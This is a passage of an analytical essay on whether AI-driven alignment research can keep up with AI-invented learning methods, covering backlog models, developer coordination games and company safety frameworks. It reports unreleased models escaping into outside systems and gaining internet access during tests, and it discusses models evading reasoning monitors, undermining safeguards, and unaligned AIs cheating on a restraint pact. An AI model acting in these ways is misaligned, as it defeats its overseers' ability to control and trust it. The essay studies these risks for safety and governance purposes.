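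Economists often describe limited substitution with the formula

speed = (½Lᵏ + ½Cᵏ)^(1/k),

where k is zero or less. As k approaches zero, this becomes the square-root rule. The further k falls below zero, the less labour can replace compute. The table sets C to 1 and shows how much faster research goes as labour speeds up.

| Labour speed-up | Square-root rule | k = −0.2 | k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
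| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 2 |

When labour speeds up 10-fold, the three versions give fairly similar results, but at 1,000-fold they differ by a factor of about sixteen. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but data from this early stage can't reliably show which version will hold later. The formula is also sensitive to its starting point, because its equal weights can be right only if labour and compute are in balance now. For a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher, the version with k = −1 absurdly implies that hiring any number of brilliant colleagues would at most double its progress.

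Even with plenty of experiments, software can't become more efficient forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI fully automates AI research, before reaching effective limits. Forethought equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, since effective compute for training has been growing about tenfold a year. The paper runs many simulations, drawing values for this and its other assumptions from wide ranges. One critic on LessWrong worried that readers would mistake this formal presentation for evidence that the estimates are well grounded. That seems a fair warning, since running more simulations can't make the starting assumptions more accurate.

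A limit on software progress would also limit the backlog. If each year's worth of progress brought one new method, alignment researchers would face between 6 and 16 methods in total. At the speeds in the first example, the sixth method would have an aligned version 3 months after its discovery, and the sixteenth 6 months after its own. The team would eventually catch up, but the longest delays would be for the last and most powerful methods.

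### Which bottlenecks slow alignment

A shortage of computing power probably slows capabilities research more than alignment research. Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. For example, the agents that repaired ten alignment failures trained each small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. If compute for experiments is the main constraint on discovery, AI labour will speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. This advantage is smaller if a new method's failures appear only in large models, because alignment researchers will need large training runs too.

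A shortage of human judgment has the opposite effect, because alignment is harder to check against objective measures.

The fourfold speed-up in the first example could arise in this way. Suppose 1 of the 6 months needed to align a method is human judgment that AI can't speed up, and AI does the other 5 months of work ten times as fast. The total is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 months. Even with infinitely fast AI, the team would need a month for each method.

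If discovery depends on compute, as in Cotra's model, and x is the speed-up of AI labour, then under the square-root rule a new method arrives every 12/√x months and takes 1 + 5/x months to align. At x = 10, methods arrive every 3.8 months and take 1.5 months each to align, so the team has a larger share of its time free than before automation. A backlog begins only when x reaches about 134, or about 2,000 with k = −0.2. With k = −1, no backlog develops because discovery never gets more than twice as fast.

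People who expect compute to hold back AI progress therefore have a reason to be more optimistic about delegation. But a labour speed-up in the hundreds may not be far-fetched. GovAI's September 2026 report *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of researchers now work on the most advanced AI, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions. In the model, alignment keeps up early on but falls behind later, when AI is more capable and mistakes are more dangerous. After years of comfortable margins, a team could wrongly conclude that it would always keep up.

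The time needed for human judgment might not stay fixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. If this trend continues, AI could take over part of the month allotted to people in the model. But agreement shows only that the AI makes choices similar to the researchers', and on fuzzy tasks the researchers may be wrong.

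Developers can also save time by relying less on human judgment. Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Such filtering is hard to avoid at this scale, and it works well if the automated checks reliably pick out the worst cases. But if the checks miss the same problems as the agents, the serious cases may be among the transcripts that no person reviews.

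Existing evidence supports the assumption about compute better than the assumption about judgment. Nobody appears to have measured how many months of human judgment it takes to align a new method, or how that number changes as AI improves. For the extreme case of full recursive self-improvement, The Decoder reports that Anthropic described whether alignment can be solved as "something we are least certain about", because rare cases of misalignment might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

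### The share of AI research that goes to safety

AI labour runs on computing power, so a company that wants faster alignment research has to take some from other uses. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety research between 13 and 20 July 2026. Within the research that AI carried out, safety's share was about 12%.

IT之家 reports several reasons to treat these figures as conservative. Anthropic didn't count work that improves both capabilities and safety, or the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. Safety research also tends to need less compute, so its share of compute understates its share of effort. But the figures cover only one week and include all safety research, and preparation for new learning methods may be a small part of that. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it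 had promised.

The 12% figure is the nearest available measure of how Anthropic divides AI labour between safety and capabilities, so it is a rough starting point for estimating how much shifting labour to alignment would help. In the first example, discovery is ten times as fast and alignment four times as fast. If those speeds result from giving alignment 12% of AI labour, and each kind of research speeds up in proportion to the labour it gets, raising alignment's share to about 14.6% would stop the backlog from growing. Discovery would slow to about 9.7 times its original speed, and alignment would rise to about 4.9 times. If speed instead grows with the square root of labour, alignment would need a share of about 17.6%.

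Either change is modest and would slow the company's capabilities progress only a little. This is the model's most encouraging result, but it depends on AI labour being the constraint on alignment work. If the constraint is human judgment, the company would have to move people instead, and compute figures don't show how it divides its researchers' attention.

GovAI wants governments to require companies to report how they allocate research spending, which would make it easier to compare Anthropic with its competitors. Compute would be a practical place to start because Anthropic considers it one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

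METR could estimate that capabilities were improving twice as fast because an index of benchmark scores went back several years, but alignment has no comparable index. AISI judges in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that the gap is "growing fast", including for the risk that developers lose control of highly intelligent systems. Researchers could check whether alignment is keeping up with new learning methods in particular by recording when each important method came into use and when it had an aligned, competitive version. A few years of such records would show whether the delays were getting longer.

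## Holding back methods until they can be aligned

Both timing objections assume that developers use a new learning method as soon as it works, but they could wait. If nobody used a method until its aligned version existed, the adaptation lag would be zero, and a backlog of methods would be much less dangerous because none of them would be in use. In the earlier example, where ten methods arrive each year and the alignment team can handle eight, developers who waited would adopt eight a year instead of ten. This loss is modest if every developer waits, but one who waits alone could fall behind.

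### Would unaligned systems join a pact?

Christiano relied on this kind of restraint when he hoped that demonstrating the danger would persuade developers to treat a research programme with care. He even thought a sufficiently persuasive and accomplished person could probably get AI researchers to agree to restrict access to AI if it proved dangerous.

If a minority uses a dangerous method, a majority with aligned AI can also stop the minority instead of copying it, for example by cutting off the minority's supply of chips. To do this, the majority has to find out about the method and act together while it is still a majority.

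Dai's objection was that unaligned AIs would not join a pact to wait, because they gain from every month that aligned AIs spend waiting. For illustration, suppose unaligned systems hold 1% of all resources and have promised not to use a new method for two years. If they keep the promise, they still hold 1%. If they break it, their resources double each year while everyone else's grow by half, so they end up with about 1.8%. If the majority catches them, they lose everything. Systems that care only about their expected share will cheat unless their chance of being caught is at least 43%.

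If the same growth happens every month, cheating would bring the unaligned systems about 91% of all resources, and deterring them would take a 99% chance of getting caught. A pact with them therefore depends on its enforcement, which has to be nearly perfect for the methods that produce the fastest growth.

For now, the parties to a pact would be companies and governments. The people who run them would suffer from an AI takeover like everyone else, so Dai's objection applies to them less directly, though they might still fail to hold back methods.

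### A game between two developers

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses a game in which two parties, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the party that does it and nothing to the other. It also causes expected damage r, which both parties suffer equally.

The result depends on whether the risks add up, as they do when each process can go wrong separately. If, for instance, such a process either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which, then running a second process adds no risk beyond that of the first.

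| What the parties do | Payoffs if the risks add up | Payoffs if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r each | 1 − r each |
| Only one starts | 1 − r for that party, −r for the other | The same |
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 each |

If the risks add together, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other party does. Both will therefore start if r is less than 1. When r is between ½ and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both start but would have been better off if neither had. In Conitzer's example r is ¾, and each party ends up with −½. If r is only ¼, both start and both gain ½. If r is 3/2, neither has any reason to start, even alone.

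If the risk is no greater when both parties start than when only one does, and r is 3/2, each party's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If its rival starts, a party loses 3/2 by holding back but only ½ by starting too. If its rival holds back, a party gets 0 by also holding back and loses ½ by starting. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both parties hold back and one in which both start. Conitzer thinks this version is closer to the argument that a company might as well go ahead because its rivals will anyway.

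Conitzer compares the parties to neighbours in a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material. Either one could burn down the building by lighting candles. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too, but it would be crazy for them to end up in that situation. Conitzer's best explanation for how they could is habit. The neighbours always used tiny candles that did no harm, and now the shops sell only large ones. AI companies may likewise expect everyone to press ahead because everyone always has.

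The two games call for different remedies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by breaking an agreement even if the other keeps it, so somebody has to enforce it. In the Stag Hunt, each party only needs enough confidence in the other. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is the better choice when

−(1 − p)r > 1 − r, or equivalently p > 1/r.

A party has to be more than 67% sure that its rival will hold back when r is 3/2, but only 10% sure when r is 10. So the more dangerous both parties believe a method to be, the less they have to trust each other.

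Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the two versions. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between ⅔ and 1 and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, neither party should start, whatever the other does.

All this assumes that the parties agree about r. A company that puts r at ¼ will start even if its rival puts it at 10. This supports Christiano's hope for a clear demonstration of the danger, since evidence that raises the optimist's estimate could do more than a promise. A party that doesn't suffer the damage, like Dai's unaligned AIs, will always start. If the risks don't add together, the other party then does best to start too, however large r is.

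### Waiting instead of giving up

Conitzer's parties choose between starting and never starting, but the delegation argument only requires them to wait for an aligned version, which should be easier to agree on. Suppose the risks add up, and an aligned version would reduce r from ¾ to ¼. Each party then gets ½ if both wait and −½ if both start immediately. A party that starts early gains only a head start and adds ½ to the damage it suffers itself.

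If a head start benefits the party that has it by g and harms the other party by the same amount, starting early is worthwhile only when g is greater than ½. A head start of a few weeks may be worth less than that, while one of three years could be worth far more. Faster alignment research therefore shortens the wait and makes developers more willing to wait. By the same reasoning, restraint is most likely to fail for the methods that take longest to align. If no aligned version of a method is possible, waiting for one means giving up the method.

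### How companies would use the time

Waiting is useful only if somebody aligns the method in the meantime. The companies plan to use AI for much of this work, but Michael Dickens doubts that they will assign enough AI to it. They already employ many human researchers, and only a small minority work on alignment. Dickens expects them to divide their human-level AIs in the same way. The first company to build such AIs will be at most a few months ahead of the next, so it will have the same reason as today to keep improving capabilities.

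A company could reply that current systems are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when that is no longer true. Dickens would find this easier to believe if the company already put safety first. Anthropic estimates that about 12% of its AI-run research in one week of July went to safety, which fits this prediction fairly well.

One commenter answered that a small share might be enough, because a company that keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment still gets a more powerful alignment workforce as its AI improves. This is true, but whether that workforce would keep up depends on how much harder alignment becomes, as in the backlog model. The same commenter thought that pausing capabilities work for even a few years, once AI was roughly at human level, would greatly improve the situation, but considered this unlikely to happen.

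*Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) argues that the companies' plans will also leave people less able to supervise the work. OpenAI says it is on course to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In six months, the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold. Piper expects hundreds of thousands of AI agents to do the research while people read reports written by other AIs. People don't have enough attention to check so many agents, and a manager might still be reading about one model when the report on the next arrives.

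Piper quotes statements in which Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and OpenAI says automated research will produce models that "directly enhance human welfare". Conitzer cites a post on recursive self-improvement in which Anthropic writers argue that bottlenecks such as drug trials and election dates will limit how quickly most people's lives change. The writers also encourage work on ways to slow or pause AI development.

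These answers mostly address benefits and the speed of social change, not Piper's point about who will understand the research. OpenAI's chief scientist largely concedes that point, writing that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. Conitzer goes further and calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did. Conitzer does think some help from AI is a good idea. A pause that gave human researchers time to study a new method would therefore be more useful than one in which they only waited for an AI to evaluate it.

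### What should trigger a delay

Developers also need to know which methods to hold back. Through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology is trying to identify thresholds with the help of developers, evaluators and governments. The institute says there is still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. In its first post on the subject, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

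Conitzer saw this lack of consensus at an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit. A working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Some members asked for fewer weaknesses in computer security, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems. One condition was that the resulting AI must not take over most of the universe with space probes. Another person assigned to the group had declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list.

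The Institute for Security and Technology expects self-improvement to come from many compounding gains rather than one breakthrough. A threshold based on those gains could detect a new method inside a company if the method noticeably sped up the whole process and the company shared its data. The threshold would probably miss a method that made models harder to align without making research much faster. It could apply to a rival only if the rival took part or a government required it to.

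*递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a column in 虎嗅网, proposes five tiers of regulation based on what AI does in the research process. Ordinary assistance would need no special limits, while a system that optimises towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. The third tier would require outside testing for systems that can form their own hypotheses and modify their structure. A system that does most of the research would need a licence and continuous audits. The fifth tier would ban, in principle, unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement. The column also recommends dividing up the work so that no system both proposes a change and judges it.

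The third tier is well suited to new learning methods because it applies once AI starts inventing them, however capable the result is. It would cover purely internal work if a regulator could inspect the company. A rival in another country wouldn't be covered unless its own government adopted similar rules, and a method that people invented might not trigger the tier.

### What company frameworks cover

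METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks from their models. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose policies covered autonomous AI improvement. Google DeepMind described the risk as the misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress. A company that deliberately uses a new method in its own research may not consider that misuse.

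OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then have strong security controls. A model is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

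This halt applies during development, so it could catch a method that OpenAI uses only internally. But OpenAI measures capability and speed, and a method could make alignment harder without changing either very much. The speed test is also slow to trigger. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, so if "several months" means four months, about four generations would appear before the threshold took effect. The capability test could give earlier warning if researchers can recognise a superhuman scientist in time.

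OpenAI also studies some abilities without setting thresholds for them, including the ability to undermine safeguards. If a model that is High or Critical in another area shows this ability, OpenAI's safeguards must withstand it. This requirement might catch a method that makes models better at hiding their plans, if OpenAI's tests detect the change.

California and the European Union now require large developers to document how they manage such risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to those rules. One of its risk tiers covers models that can reliably evade monitoring of their written reasoning, which is relevant to techniques like recurrent depth. But the framework covers OpenAI's released models, and internal ones only "in some cases", when the risk is that a model will get around oversight. A method still at the research stage could fall outside it. Neither OpenAI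 framework gives the company control over a rival's methods.

### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In August, it paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a security test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI was also concerned by early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

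OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and said in *Path to Astra* that the model needed stronger safeguards. It released Astra within days. The threshold therefore made a practical difference, but it concerned Astra's skill at hacking, not its reported use of recurrent depth.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed another case of a model gaining internet access and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. Both pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop. But OpenAI was responding to visible security failures, and it may be harder to stop for a method that only seems difficult to align. The second pause also lasted only eleven days, while OpenAI took fifteen months to publish broad tests for monitoring its reasoning models.

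OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a standing rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that such arguments could inform decisions about developing a system and using it internally. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

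This is the OpenAI safeguard most likely to catch a new method that nobody outside the company has seen, because it applies to a training run before anyone knows how capable the model will be. The documentation would have to explain what is new about the method and why existing alignment techniques should still work. But a change to the network itself, such as recurrent depth, might go unexamined until the reinforcement learning stage. The safeguard also wouldn't cover small experiments, which don't count as frontier runs, even though AI agents might do most of their inventing there.

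OpenAI also reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for all three stages, including isolated environments during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

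A review before staff use could keep a dangerous internal method out of everyday work. But it will miss the danger if the alignment tests were designed for an older method and the new one fails differently. The reviewers may also rely on an AI's assurance that the model is safe. Conitzer points out that judges already tend to defer to simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, and a superhuman AI would be much harder to contradict. The 35-second stop helps only after somebody notices a problem.

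### Methods found by a rival

A company's own rules don't bind its competitors, so OpenAI has also looked for a joint approach. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, though they might find it hard to agree. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, together with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier.

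OpenAI then proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It hasn't said exactly where that limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

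Shared limits could give each company more confidence that the others will hold back. That may be enough if Conitzer's game is a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma governments would also need to punish cheating. A check on monitoring is a sensible place to start, because it would apply to recurrent depth and similar techniques whether OpenAI or a rival introduced them.

OpenAI suggests tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity alone would miss some important methods, because teaching a model to reason by trial and error can make it much more capable without improving its text prediction.

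Verifying a pact may be the hardest part. Inspectors would need to see much the same kind of confidential detail that Anthropic redacted from METR's study. Companies might show it to a trusted inspector who kept it from competitors, but a rival that refused inspection could use a new method for months before anyone else knew it existed.
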